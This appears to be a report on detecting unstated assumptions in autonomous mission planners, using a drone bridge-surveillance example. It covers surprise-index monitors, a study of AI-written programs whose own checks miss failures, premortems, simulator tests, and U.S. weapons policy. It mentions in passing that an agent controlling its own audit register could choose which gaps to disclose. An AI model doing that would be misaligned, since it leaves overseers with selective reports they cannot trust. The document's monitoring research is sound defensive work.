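Suppose the simulator's prediction of the robot's position along its path is normally distributed, with a mean of 3 metres and a standard deviation of 1 metre. If the robot is at 2.8 metres, the index is 0.84. If it is at 1.3 metres, the index is 0.09, which would trigger a new assessment if the threshold were 0.25.

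The researchers placed sandbags in a real robot's path, and in other runs a cardboard box. The index was clearly lower when the simulator had no record of these obstacles than when it included the sandbags. Nobody had to write a check for sandbags or list "the floor is flat" as an assumption.

But someone still has to choose what to monitor, and here that was only the robot's position. In the bridge mission, the index would stay high if the aircraft followed their predicted paths, even if the whole camp woke up. To detect the disturbance, the software would have to predict something about the camp, such as how many lights should be on at 0300. Its designers would have to think of the people in the camp, though not of the valley walls or even of engine noise.

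They would also have to choose a threshold. In simulation, a higher one produced more accurate estimates of success but triggered more reassessments, which took about 46 seconds each. *Using Surprise Index for Competency Assessment in Autonomous Decision-Making* (2023) also points out that rare but normal events, such as a few lights at 0300 because a baby is awake, are hard to tell apart from events the model does not explain.

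### Programs that failed without an alarm

*Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) compared both kinds of monitor on the same failures. The researchers had AI agents write programs that, like a conventional planner, could carry out a task without calling a language model at every step. The agents ran their programs, studied the failures and revised the code until it scored well. In some versions, the researchers also told the agents to declare what each rule relied on, such as what an action achieves or how fast things move, and to write a check for it.

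The researchers then froze the programs and changed the environment in ways that still allowed success. They counted a program as failing if its score fell below half the original. They counted a monitor as having missed a failure if it raised an alarm in fewer than five of ten runs.

There were five kinds of task. Seaquest and Kangaroo are arcade games, and Craftax is a survival game. In service autoscaling, the program adds and removes computers to keep an online service within its targets. In AppWorld, it compiles a daily report from several apps. Cao, Deng and Kersting compared the programs' own checks with two other monitors:

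- **The outcome rule** raises an alarm when the number of successes in a run, such as divers rescued, falls below half the program's normal average.
- **The general monitor** learns the usual ranges of many recorded quantities from 20 normal runs, such as how often each kind of object moves or disappears. It raises an alarm when a run leaves those ranges.

The table gives the results for programs written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running on GPT-6.1 Sol. In each pair, the first figure is the share of failures missed. The second is the share of needless alarms, meaning alarms raised when the environment had changed but the program still worked.

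| Task | Failures | Program's own checks | Outcome rule | General monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 168 | 52% / 23% | 7% / 11% | 5% / 69% |
| Kangaroo | 22 | 55% / 8% | 9% / 0% | 18% / 58% |
| Service autoscaling | 25 | 64% / 13% | 8% / 0% | 0% / 52% |
| AppWorld | 28 | 89% / 0% | Not available | 61% / 40% |
| Craftax | 8 | 0% / 32% | 25% / 7% | 0% / 100% |

The checks missed more than half of the failures in every task except Craftax, where they caught all eight. Other models' programs did no better overall. In service autoscaling, programs by six other models missed 65% of the failures.

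The outcome rule has an advantage because it closely resembles the researchers' definition of failure. Still, it is one line of code that any of the agents could have written. It was not available in AppWorld, where the program cannot check whether its report is correct.

The agents could deal with these failures. When the researchers called Codex back without telling it what had changed, it repaired 69 of the 77 unreported Seaquest failures in one set of tests, and every unreported failure in service autoscaling and AppWorld. Given unlabelled recordings, Codex also identified a change in all 120 failing Seaquest runs and in none of the 80 unchanged ones.

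A correct check can still miss a failure. One program played Seaquest, a video game in which a submarine rescues divers, and checked that touching a diver added one to the number on board. The researchers then made the divers swim away when the submarine came close, and the program never touched one again. Rescues fell from 3.6 per run to zero, but the check raised no alarm because it had nothing to test.

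A record of how often each check applies would have exposed the problem. When the researchers set normal ranges only for contradictions, the Seaquest checks missed 61% of failures. When they added ranges for confirmations, the checks missed 15%, with little change in false alarms on unchanged runs. The researchers had chosen those settings on the same data, but the settings also worked on other Codex programs, missing 11% to 20% of failures. Programs by the six other models still missed 48%.

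The bridge planner could use the same idea. Suppose it checks that the camera follows each person from one end of the deck to the other. If everybody crosses underneath, the check never runs, so it never fails. But a report that the check ran 40 times last night and not once tonight would give the operator a reason to look at the riverbank.

### Telling the agent what the checks are for

Cao, Deng and Kersting then added one paragraph to Codex's instructions and had it write new programs. The paragraph explained that the program would run alone, that its environment might change, and that only a failed check could call Codex back. The share of missed failures fell from 69% to 6% in Seaquest and from 95% to 0% in AppWorld. The researchers had wrongly predicted in writing that many misses would remain in both cases.

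In Seaquest, Codex's checks on individual assumptions did not improve. However, all 16 new programs added what was in effect an outcome monitor, a check that rescues kept happening within a time limit. Without such checks, they would have missed 70% of failures. Outcome monitoring was impossible in AppWorld, so Codex's programs compared independent answers to the same question. For example, they checked whether an app's filtered list matched the result of filtering the full list themselves.

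The same paragraph helped the three open models the researchers tested in AppWorld much less. Misses fell from 94% to 84% for Qwen3.8-27B but rose from 86% to 100% for gemma-4-31B and from 51% to 87% for Mistral-Medium-3.5. The 51% was misleadingly low because half of Mistral-Medium-3.5's programs had raised an alarm every day. Teams that rely on this instruction therefore need to test it with the model they use.

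In most tasks, the original instructions never mentioned that the program would run unattended, so the agents may not have had a fair chance. But the AppWorld instructions did mention it, and Codex's checks did worst there. A more serious weakness is the small number of programs and changes, which means the exact percentages could easily differ in another set of tests. In Kangaroo, the true share of misses could be anywhere from 13% to 91%, and five changes in Seaquest caused 187 of the 295 failures across all the programs.

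### How many needless alarms are acceptable?

A monitor can avoid missing failures by raising an alarm at almost anything. When the researchers told Codex to build a Seaquest monitor that recorded every kind of object and the range of every number, it missed no failures but raised an alarm on 99.8% of runs in which nothing had changed.

The general monitor has a milder form of this problem, because it detects changes whether or not they do harm. In Seaquest, about three in ten changed cases were failures, but harmful changes may be rarer in real missions. Suppose conditions change on 100 missions and ruin ten of them. At the Seaquest rates, the general monitor would catch nine or ten of the failures and raise 62 needless alarms. The outcome rule would catch about nine and raise ten needless alarms, while the programs' own checks would catch about five and raise 21.

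Whether 62 needless alarms are too many depends on how much value is lost to each one. Cao, Deng and Kersting estimated this for service autoscaling by replaying ten-day deployments in which conditions changed. Without repairs, the programs delivered 63% of their normal value. They delivered 74% when their own checks called the agent and 89% when the general monitor did. Subtracting the value of a full day's work for each call lowered these last two figures to 70% and 81%, and the general monitor kept its lead until the deduction reached 3.7 days' work per call.

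The bridge team loses little when an alarm makes the operator look at one photograph, but an alarm that recalls four aircraft may leave the bridge unwatched for the night. An operator who has seen several needless alarms may also start to ignore them.

### From games and software to vehicles

Vehicles have a close equivalent to the silent diver check. On the bridge mission, every check on fuel, radio link and position could pass while the mission failed to achieve its purpose. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of about 150 ways to judge a robot's behaviour, finds that rule-based checks offer the strongest guarantees, but only where the rule, the estimate of the robot's state and the model of its motion represent the task. "Bridge deck in view" is easy to check reliably, but it does not fully represent what the commander wanted.

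The success of the outcome rule is harder to reproduce on the bridge aircraft. A game counts rescues, and a software service can measure whether it meets its targets, but nothing on the aircraft measures whether the commander is learning who crosses the river or whether the camp is undisturbed. In this respect the mission is more like AppWorld, where comparing independent sources worked best. The aircraft's camera could count people on the roads leading to the bridge as well as on the deck. If 12 people approach from one side and nobody appears on the deck, the software has evidence of another crossing, even though its definition of observation does not include one. The software could also compare the stored camp boundary with the tents the camera records on the way in.

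The general monitor needs 20 normal runs to learn what is usual. A drone that inspects the same pipeline every day could supply them, but a team sent to a new valley could not, and much of what it met there might look abnormal. The changes in the study were also not designed to evade the monitors, since most of them came from AI sessions that had not seen the programs. An enemy who knew what a monitor measured could try to keep those quantities normal.

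A vehicle also needs a safe response to an alarm. Codex could run its program in the changed game and revise it, but an aircraft in flight usually needs a fallback prepared in advance. On Ariane 5, the prepared response to an out-of-range value was a shutdown, which led to the loss of the rocket.

### When the first act cannot be undone

An outcome monitor has nothing to compare until the system has acted. That delay was tolerable in the simulated Seaquest deployments because each day of failure reduced only that day's score. Waiting three days after the general monitor's alarm lost about a fifth of the ten-day value. But when the Patriot battery fired at the Tornado, the loss of the aircraft was the first result that could have shown the radar symbol to be wrong.

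Some actions last long enough for their early results to reveal a failed assumption. In Tempe, the software repeatedly predicted that the woman was stationary while she kept moving. A monitor comparing those predictions with her actual positions might have raised an alarm a few seconds before the crash. It would have needed its own record of her positions, because the main software kept discarding its record.

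A robot can check its listed assumptions before it moves if its sensors already cover enough of its environment. The robot with a camera above its maze could often detect violations long before they caused problems. The robot in the grid sensed only its immediate surroundings, so it had to start moving before its checks revealed much.

The bridge team could collect early evidence for an outcome monitor by sending one aircraft to a distant orbit and watching the camp for ten minutes before the others came closer. If lights came on, the operator could call off the rest of the plan, having disturbed the camp only slightly. A missile launch has no such trial step, so a search for unlisted assumptions has to happen before anyone fires.

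## Can unstated assumptions be found before the plan is carried out?

People can search for unlisted assumptions in the plan itself or in the software that produced it. Reading the plan requires no access to the code, and it works best for assumptions that somebody on the team half knows, such as why the commander put the camp off limits. Searching the software is better for finding defaults, such as one that treats unsurveyed ground as free, which no reader of the finished plan could see.

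### Working back from a plan's choices

RAND, a research institute that advises the U.S. military, developed *assumption-based planning* for the Army's long-range plans. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, describe five steps:

1. List the important assumptions behind an existing plan. An assumption is important if the plan would have to change significantly were it false.
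2. Pick out the vulnerable ones, which a plausible event could make false during the period the plan covers.
3. Define signposts, events that would show that an assumption is failing.
4. Define shaping actions, which help to keep the assumption true.
5. Define hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

If the bridge team listed the assumption "people in the camp will not hear the aircraft", lights coming on in the camp would be a signpost that a runtime monitor could watch for. Flying higher would be a shaping action, and preparing a wider orbit would be a hedging action.

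Dewar and colleagues count even an apparent fact as an assumption if it could turn out to be false. One of their examples is "The Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks", which sounds like a fact but depends on indirect measurement. Joint doctrine would let planners record that number as a fact and not revisit it. Under RAND's rule, planners would list the stored camp boundary as an assumption.

To find implicit assumptions, reviewers look for choices in the plan and ask what would have to be true for each one to be right. An army's decision to stress offensive operations over defensive ones reveals more than a promise to train the best possible soldiers, because no army would plan to train bad ones. The bridge planner placed its orbits just outside the camp boundary when it could have placed them further away. That makes sense only if staying outside the boundary is enough to leave the camp undisturbed,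 so a reviewer who asks about the choice gets close to the noise problem without already having noise in mind.

In the Army project that produced the method, the researchers read the documents for a proposed doctrine and interviewed its authors. They agreed on 23 assumptions, eight of them implicit. One was that American long-range weapons would be effective. The documents relied on this throughout but did not discuss what to do if it proved false.

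Dewar reports in *Assumption-Based Planning*, a later book on the method, that a typical application finds at least one or two implicit assumptions that are important and vulnerable. One manufacturing company's plans appeared to depend on the economic boom continuing. The head of planning was surprised when the researchers pointed this out in late 2000, and the market fell before the company had fully considered a downturn.

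These cases show that outsiders can find assumptions that planners have missed, but nobody compared the five steps with an ordinary careful reading by the same outsiders, so it is unclear whether the steps are better. Dewar and colleagues concede that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works. They use the weaker test of whether planners find it useful.

They also say that planners cannot know when the list of assumptions is complete, although it should improve with each planning cycle. Dewar recommends showing the list to a newcomer and explaining that these are all the important assumptions the planners could think of. He writes that some of the most critical implicit assumptions were found this way. A newcomer who reads only the plan would still miss the vehicle's 10-centimetre default radius, because nothing in the plan looks like a choice of radius.

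### Imagining that the mission has failed

In a *premortem*, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and explains why. In the procedure described in *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007), the leader announces, after a briefing on the plan, that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down every reason they can think of for the failure, including those they would normally be too polite to mention. They take turns reading out one reason each until the leader has recorded them all, and the project manager then looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

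In a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who imagined that it might happen, according to *The premortem*, an online review of the evidence. The experimenters did not assess whether the reasons were any good. A bridge team that listed 13 reasons instead of ten, for example, could have added only three variations on bad weather. Klein, who cites the experiment, overstates its result when he writes that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for it.

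Several later experiments measured people's confidence in a plan. In one from 2010, which *The premortem* also summarises, 178 students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. A premortem lowered their confidence about twice as much as listing the plan's pros and cons, or only its cons. In *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020), 53 students reviewed a plan for changing their passwords after a possible security breach, and a premortem again lowered confidence more than imagining success or doing an unrelated task. But each experiment used only one plan, so neither can show whether a premortem lowers confidence more in a bad plan than in a good one.

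The best evidence comes from a 2016 experiment by Gallop and colleagues with 101 experienced programme managers and engineers. Teams of four to six people had 45 minutes to find the risks in adding a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. The scenario came from a real project, so the researchers knew which serious risks the original planners had missed. Some teams used a premortem and others brainstormed. Expert judges who did not know which method each team had used found that the premortem teams identified more risks that were both creative and plausible. The premortem teams also found more of the risks that the original planners had missed. At most 25 teams took part, and all of them worked on the same scenario, but the experiment did test whether people found real omissions.

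Premortems seem especially good at revealing what someone already knows but has not mentioned. Klein describes a project to supply software to military air-campaign planners. A man who had been silent throughout a long kickoff meeting wrote that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers had already built a faster version but had been reluctant to bring it up.

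The bridge team could begin by supposing that it is 0600 and the mission has failed. If the commander or one of his staff is present, somebody may well suggest that it failed because the camp woke up. The designer might then add that the planner has no information about noise. Somebody would mention the valley walls only if they had a reason to think about acoustics.

### The key assumptions check

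Intelligence analysts have a similar problem when a judgement comes to seem obvious. The CIA's tradecraft primer describes a *key assumptions check*, in which analysts write down their current conclusion and then every premise, stated or unstated, that must be true for it to hold. They challenge each premise by asking why it must be true and whether it would hold under all conditions. They keep the premises the conclusion depends on and note what information would undermine them.

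The primer uses the sniper attacks around Washington in October 2002 as an example. Many people assumed that the killer was a white man acting alone and driving a white van. The police eventually arrested two Black men in a blue car. None of these assumptions was foolish, but each narrowed the search. A written list would have made it easier to assess the evidence for the van.

The questions suit old records well because one of them is whether a premise was true in the past but may no longer be. An analyst who applied that question to "the route clears the camp" would need to check the age of the boundary. There is little direct evidence on how much the check improves analysis, however, and as with RAND's method, analysts with the same training may find the same premises too obvious to write down.

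### Changing the simulated world

Engineers can test the planner directly by changing a fact that ought to matter and seeing whether the plan changes. A simulator makes this possible even for facts the planner has no variable for, because the simulator can contain things that the planner does not. For the noise problem, the test would run as follows:

1. Build two versions of the valley. In one, nobody can hear the aircraft. In the other, anyone within two kilometres of an aircraft wakes up.
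2. Run the planner in both, giving it everything that its files, sensors and operator could supply.
3. Compare the routes.
4. Fly both plans in simulation and count how many people wake up.

The planner has no field for noise, so it produces the same route for both valleys and displays the same 97% chance of success. In the first valley the people in the camp sleep until morning, but in the second they wake soon after the aircraft arrive. The plan therefore depends on nobody hearing the aircraft.

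The fourth step is necessary because an unchanged route is a fault only if it leads to a bad result. The count of people awake must come from the simulator because the planner's own score would be perfect in both valleys. The negation test starts from a language model's own list of assumptions. In this method the engineers supply the fact, so it also works on planners that cannot list their assumptions.

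Somebody still had to think of noise to put it in the simulator. Engineers can reduce this dependence by using a script to make changes mechanically. For each record the planner reads, the script could alter the thing described and leave the record alone. It would move the camp, add a mast to unsurveyed ground, or send people under the bridge. If the planner reads 200 records and the script tries three changes for each, that is 600 runs, or 100 minutes at ten seconds a run. Moving the tents 300 metres would put them under the aircraft, and the engineers would learn that the plan depends on an old boundary they had not specifically suspected.

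Software testers use a related method, *metamorphic testing*, when they do not know the right output but do know how a change in the input should affect it. Zhi Quan Zhou and Liqun Sun applied it to Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, and reported in 2019 that adding random laser points outside the driving area could make the software miss obstacles inside it. Unlike the change in the bridge test, the added points should have made no difference.

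A simulator has its own tacit assumptions. If sound spreads evenly in every direction in the simulated valley, the test will reveal the noise problem but not the effect of the walls. The Ariane 5 project ran many simulated flights, but they used software models in place of the units that later failed.

### Giving the task to another planner

Two planners built separately by different teams may have different defaults. Suppose the bridge team gives the same order, map and forecast to a second planner that treats unsurveyed ground as blocked. The second planner's route goes around the strip where the radio mast stands, while the first planner's route goes straight through it. Neither planner lists its assumption about unsurveyed ground, but an engineer who asks why the routes differ will soon find it.

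Many differences between the plans will be harmless, since two good planners may pass a hill on opposite sides. Engineers can sort the differences by running each plan through the other planner's checks. If the first planner's route passes the second planner's checks around the hill but fails them across the strip, only the strip needs investigation.

Agreement is much less informative than disagreement, because people working separately can make the same mistakes. In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities independently write 27 versions of a missile-defence program from the same specification, then ran each version on a million tests. The programs failed on the same tests far more often than they would have by chance, because separate programmers had found the same parts of the problem difficult.

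The bridge planners would also share their inputs. If both read the same camp boundary from the same file, their routes will avoid the same out-of-date area, and if neither has a variable for noise, it will not cause their plans to differ. In *Accountable partial understanding*, Dykstra (2026) argues that two AI models checking each other's work provide redundancy but not a truly independent check if they have the same prompts, tools, data sources and organisational incentives. A second planner would therefore be more useful to the bridge team if it used a different map supplier, or a recent photograph in place of the stored boundary.

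### Searching the code and design documents

Some assumptions are easiest to find in the software. An engineer can list every setting left at its default, every number without a unit, and every stored field that the planner never reads. The list of default settings would include how the map layer treats unknown ground. The list of unread fields would include the survey date of a boundary that the planner treats as current.

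Li and colleagues sorted the assumptions in research papers into 14 categories, which could serve as a checklist for finding unstated assumptions. The categories include the physics of the vehicle, its starting conditions, sensing, timing, the limits of its controls, faults, other agents in the environment, and human behaviour. For each assumption, they also recorded the stated consequences of its failure. They searched for the word "assume" and for phrases such as "given", "subject to" and "provided that". The same search would make as much sense in a design document.

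An empty category can be useful because it may point to assumptions nobody has stated. If the bridge planner's documents contain 30 assumptions about flight and none about human behaviour, somebody should ask what the people in the camp must do for the plan to work. However, Li and colleagues built the categories to describe published research and did not test whether the categories help engineers find assumptions they had missed in a working system.

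The search will miss assumptions that have left no trace in the code or documents, unless a category happens to suggest them. It can also produce far too many results. Dewar and colleagues set no limit for their own lists but regard 2,000 assumptions as clearly too many. Sorting them by consequence helps, and the simulator can do part of this by showing which changed settings alter the result.

### Estimating how many remain

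A team that has found 16 assumptions can use *capture-recapture* to estimate how many it has missed. Biologists use this method to estimate fish populations by marking a first catch, releasing it, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second.

Suppose one reviewer lists 12 assumptions in the bridge plan and another, working alone, lists ten. Six are on both lists. The second reviewer has found six of the first reviewer's 12, or half. If that reviewer finds about half of all the assumptions there are, the ten on the list imply a total of 20:

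N = (n₁ × n₂) / m = (12 × 10) / 6 = 20

Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists and m is the number of shared items. Together the reviewers have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different assumptions, so about four remain.

The estimate is rough because the lists are so short. If the reviewers had shared four items instead of six, the estimated total would have been 30. The estimate also depends on judgement about which items count as shared. "The boundary is current" and "the camp has not grown" may be one assumption or two, and treating them as one raises m and lowers the estimate.

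A more serious problem is that the formula treats every assumption as equally easy to find. Suppose there are really 40. Ten are conspicuous, and each reviewer has an 80% chance of noticing any one of them. The other 30 are obscure, and the chance is 10%. On average, the two reviewers would do this well:

| Assumptions | Total | Found by each reviewer | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 10 | 8 | 6.4 |
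| Obscure | 30 | 3 | 0.3 |
| All | 40 | 11 | 6.7 |

The formula gives an estimated total of 11 × 11 / 6.7, or about 18 assumptions. The reviewers have found about 15 between them, so they would conclude that three remain, when about 25 do. Their lists overlap because both reviewers noticed the same obvious assumptions, and the more the lists overlap, the lower the estimate. The number of assumptions that neither reviewer could notice has no effect on it.

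Software engineers have used capture-recapture since the early 1990s to estimate how many defects an inspection has missed. In 2000, Lionel Briand and colleagues compared such estimates with known numbers of defects and found that the estimates were usually too low, especially with few inspectors. They recommended using at least four inspectors and a formula that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. Inspectors search for defects in a finite document, which is easier than searching for everything a plan takes for granted.

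The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer reads the map code and the other interviews the commander, they may find only one assumption in common, and the formula would give 120. Choosing reviewers with different knowledge is still the better way to find assumptions, even though it makes the estimate useless. A team could use two similar reviewers to estimate the minimum number of assumptions, then add reviewers whose knowledge is as different from theirs as possible.

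### A register of what nobody has checked

The findings from a search for unstated assumptions can easily be lost before the next mission. In October 2026, Dykstra, a security researcher at RTX BBN Technologies, proposed a way to keep them. His proposal was for AI agents that change software and security settings, but most of it would fit a mission planner.

Under the proposal, each claim lists its assumptions, its evidence and the person responsible for it. For example, the claim "The route clears the camp" would include the date of the boundary survey. A *residual unknown register* records what nobody has tested, verified or modelled. Each entry is linked to a claim and an owner, and can trigger a response, such as more tests or tighter limits on what the system may do. Entries can also expire, because an unknown that is acceptable in an emergency may not be acceptable for months.

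In the bridge planner's register, one entry might record that nobody has modelled engine noise. This omission would affect the claim that the camp remains undisturbed, and the officer responsible for the no-fly rule would own the entry. Until somebody measures the sound, the entry would require aircraft to stay two kilometres from any inhabited place, so the operator would know what to do without having to interpret a warning.

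Dykstra also suggests measuring how long a system takes to detect that a claim no longer holds. An auditor could enter a new camp boundary in the database and time how long the planner takes to withdraw the claim "the route clears the camp" from plans that used the old boundary. He adds that an agent should not control the register used to judge its work, since it could then decide which of its own gaps to disclose.

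This is a framework without test results. Dykstra acknowledges that the register is "itself partial" and cannot eliminate the unknowns nobody has thought of. The register depends on the other methods to supply its entries. A long register could also overwhelm an operator, which is one reason he wants different people to see different parts of it. An operator needs only the few entries that affect the current mission, while the engineers need all of them.

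### An hour, or a few minutes

Most of these methods belong in design and rehearsal. Assumption-based planning works best on mature plans, according to Dewar and colleagues, and in the Army project it took interviews and a close reading of documents. That is too slow for a plan that software produced a minute ago, but a team can apply the method once to the planner and the type of mission. One assumption found this way, such as the narrow definition of "observation", could improve hundreds of later previews. Code searches and simulator tests could also improve many later previews, though engineers should repeat them whenever the software or its maps change. A separately built planner is probably the most expensive option, unless another manufacturer already sells one.

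A premortem is short enough to fit into a rehearsal. Klein (2003), in *The Pre-Mortem*, allows about an hour, and the torpedo teams had 45 minutes. Keysor and colleagues found no significant difference in confidence between students who did a premortem alone and those who did one in groups. With only 43 students, they could easily have missed a difference, but the result gives a lone operator some reason to try a premortem.

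An operator with five minutes can spend two of them writing down why the mission might have failed, preferably before opening the preview. Meanwhile, software can run the second planner and show where its route differs. The operator can then read the register entries that apply to the mission and ask the commander about anything still unclear, such as why the camp is off limits.

The Patriot crew that fired at the Tornado had about one minute, which was too little time to use any of this. Whether the missile criteria were too broad should have been checked when engineers set them, or at the latest before the battery went into action.

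## How much should a clean preview raise an operator's trust?

An operator who has checked a plan as well as time allows and found nothing wrong still has to decide how much safer that makes the mission. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, gives an answer that depends on three quantities:

- p is the chance that the plan rests on a misreading, before anyone looks at the preview.
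- r is the share of misreadings that would show in the preview.
- d is the chance that the operator catches a misreading that shows.

Suppose p is 0.20, r is 0.5 and d is 0.8, and the operator never objects to a sound plan. Over 1,000 missions, this happens:

1. 200 plans rest on a misreading and 800 do not.
2. Of the 200 misreadings, 100 show in the preview.
3. The operator catches 80 of those 100 and stops the plans.
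4. The other 920 plans get a clean preview. They include the 800 sound plans, 20 with a misreading that the operator overlooked, and 100 with a misreading that the preview did not show.
5. The chance that a plan with a clean preview rests on a misreading is therefore 120 in 920, or 13%.

In general, a plan with a misreading gets a clean preview with probability 1 − rd, and a sound plan always gets one. So the chance of a misreading after a clean preview is

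p(1 − rd) / (1 − prd)

With p still at 0.20, the result depends mostly on r:

| Share of misreadings that would show (r) | Risk after a clean preview, d = 0.8 | Risk if the operator misses nothing visible, d = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 17.4% | 16.7% |
| 0.5 | 13.0% | 11.1% |
| 0.9 | 6.5% | 2.4% |

The last column gives the lowest risk that careful reading can achieve, p(1 − r) / (1 − pr). If a second operator read the same preview and made independent mistakes, the chance that at least one of them caught a visible misreading would rise from 80% to 96%. With r at 0.5, this would reduce the remaining risk only from 13.0% to 11.5%. Changing the software so that r rose to 0.7 would reduce the risk to 9.9% with one reader.

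### How good are the inputs?

These values are illustrative. Only d has some experimental basis, since the best group in the convoy experiment rejected about 81% of wrong suggestions. The participants had been told what they needed to know, so 0.8 may be too high for an operator who has not been told.

Real operators also object to sound plans, which makes their approval less informative. In the ship experiment, students accepted advice to turn at rates of 72% and 68%. If an operator accepted sound and misread plans at those rates, respectively, approval would lower a 20% risk of a misread plan only to 19%.

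No published study seems to have measured r for a fielded system, so with p at 0.20 and d at 0.8, the risk after a clean preview could be anywhere from 5% to 20%. Engineers could plant 50 misreadings in a simulator and count how many change the preview, but they can plant only the kinds they have thought of. They could also collect misreadings that came to light after real missions and check each one against the preview the operator saw. Both methods would probably overestimate r, because the misreadings nobody discovers are likely to be ones that don't change the preview.

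### The same screen in a new valley

The three quantities also change with the setting. A planner's defaults suit the places where engineers developed and tested it, so p is likely to rise somewhere new. Its warnings cover problems that came up before, so r is likely to fall. Suppose p is 0.10 and r is 0.7 on a familiar route, and p is 0.30 and r is 0.3 in a valley where the team has never flown. If d is 0.8 in both places, the risk after a clean preview is about 5% on the familiar route and 25% in the valley, even though the two previews could look identical.

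A new place does not always lower r. If the map has a large blank area and the software marks it as unknown, the preview will reveal more problems than usual. But if the software treats the blank area as free of obstacles, the new place adds misreadings that the preview does not show.

Completed missions are better evidence than clean previews, because a hidden misreading can spoil a mission without changing the preview. After 100 missions without a failure, an engineer can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3%. This holds only if the next mission resembles the last hundred and somebody would have noticed a failure. For example, if nobody asked whether the camp woke up, 100 nights without a reported problem are weak evidence that it stayed asleep.

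### A safer planner with a less useful preview

Operators report the errors they see, and engineers fix them. Engineers usually learn of hidden errors only after something has gone wrong, so over time most of the errors that remain are hidden.

Suppose ten plans in every 100 rest on a misreading, five visible and five hidden. After a year of repairs, one visible misreading and all five hidden ones remain. The system is safer, since the total has fallen from ten to six, but r, the share of misreadings that are visible, has dropped from 5/10 (0.50) to 1/6 (0.17).

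| Per 100 missions, with d = 0.8 | Before the repairs | After the repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Plans that rest on a misreading | 10 | 6 |
| Misreadings the operator catches | 4 | 0.8 |
| Misread plans that go ahead | 6 | 5.2 |
| Risk after a clean preview | 6.3% | 5.2% |

The operator now stops one plan in 125, down from one in 25, but the number of misread plans that go ahead has fallen by only 13%. The planner has therefore not become five times as reliable. The operator now catches about one misreading in eight from the preview, down from four in ten.

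Engineers can avoid this by looking for hidden assumptions as well as fixing reported errors. If they had removed two visible errors and two hidden ones instead of four visible ones, the total would also have fallen to six, but r would still be 0.50, and about 3.6 misread plans would go ahead.

Previews are still worth using. In the 1,000 missions above, the preview stopped 80 plans, and reading it may take only a few minutes. But how much a clean result raises an operator's trust should depend on which kinds of error the preview can reveal.

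### What to add to the screen

A list of the factors the planner considered is easy to produce and raises r a little, but mainly for operators who already have the missing factor in mind. The list might make the plan look more thorough to anyone else.

Listing the conditions in which engineers tested the planner is more promising, because nobody has to name the missing factor. Suppose the preview includes the statement "Tested at three sites, all on flat ground with no inhabited place within 3 km." An operator who sees that tonight's mission is in a valley beside a camp has reason to think that p is higher and r lower than usual, even without knowing why the difference matters. This approach has no direct experimental support yet, and test reports describe only the conditions that somebody chose to record. A photograph of each test site would help, since it could show whether the site had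 valley walls even if nobody had thought to mention them.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets U.S. policy on AI in national security, defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, "under given conditions". By that definition, a preview that says "97% likely to succeed" is incomplete unless it also states the conditions.

A general warning that the plan may depend on unlisted conditions might correct an operator who trusts the planner too much overall, but it cannot help anyone decide which plans to question. Operators also have good reason to stop reading the warning, because it is the same for every plan.

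A warning that appears only when a mission differs markedly from the tests would answer much of that objection. Take the 920 clean previews from the first example, 120 of which hide a misreading. Suppose the software puts a warning on 92 of them, including 48 that hide a misreading. The risk of a hidden misreading is then 52% with the warning and 9% without it. These figures assume that unfamiliar missions contain far more than their share of misreadings, which engineers would have to check for each system. The warning should also include an instruction, such as to get a recent photograph, because otherwise it may only make operators refuse good and bad plans alike.

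### Matching approval to the harm

A 13% risk may be acceptable for one action and far too high for another. Let q be the chance of a misreading after a clean preview, B the benefit of carrying out a sound plan, and L the harm from carrying out a misread one. Compared with doing nothing, approval is worthwhile on average if

L / B < (1 − q) / q

With q at 13%, acting is justified only if the harm from a misreading is at most 6.7 times the benefit of a correct reading. If the operator caught every visible misreading, the limit would rise only to eight times. Watching a bridge would often meet that test, because the commander can recall the aircraft and a mistake usually wastes a night. If firing at the wrong target would do 100 times as much harm as firing at the right one would do good, the test is much harder to meet. With p at 0.20, a clean preview could justify firing only if previews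 revealed more than 96% of misreadings, even with an operator who caught every misreading they revealed.

This is the strongest argument for making approval depend on how reversible an action is. A clean preview could be enough for an action the team can stop or undo. For anything else, the operator would also need evidence from outside the planner, such as a recent photograph or a report from someone who can see the target. The rule doesn't require a precise value for r, so the team can use it even if nobody has measured r.

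People would have to decide in advance which actions are reversible, because a planner with no variable for noise would classify a low orbit beside the camp as fully reversible. The rule also helps little when waiting may do irreversible harm, as the Patriot crew believed it would.

### What current rules require

The main U.S. rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets on its own. The directive covers testing, operating limits and operators' understanding in some detail but does not require a plan preview or a list of assumptions. It excludes unarmed platforms, so it would not apply to the bridge mission if the aircraft carried only cameras.

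The directive requires realistic trials against adversaries who adapt, including "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". Before senior officials approve a weapon for development, they have to verify that the planned tests are strict enough for the possible consequences of an unintended engagement. This follows the same logic as matching approval to the harm, but it applies to a type of weapon rather than to each mission. An approved weapon needs a new senior review if its intended environment, targets or algorithms change substantially. Once it is in service, the department must monitor for changes in the environment, the data and how people use the weapon.

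The operating limits restrict time, area and other conditions to match the intentions of the commander and operator. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within them must stop or get further input from the operator. This helps guard against a weapon that wanders or takes too long. But a weapon can enforce only the limits it can measure, and it could stay within all of them while attacking something it had misclassified.

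The clauses on operators come closest to addressing tacit assumptions. Interfaces must be readily understandable to trained operators and give transparent feedback on the system's status. Training must help operators and commanders understand the system's capabilities and limitations in realistic conditions. A course that met this requirement could teach them that "observation" means a view of the bridge deck, but it could not cover limitations the engineers had not discovered.

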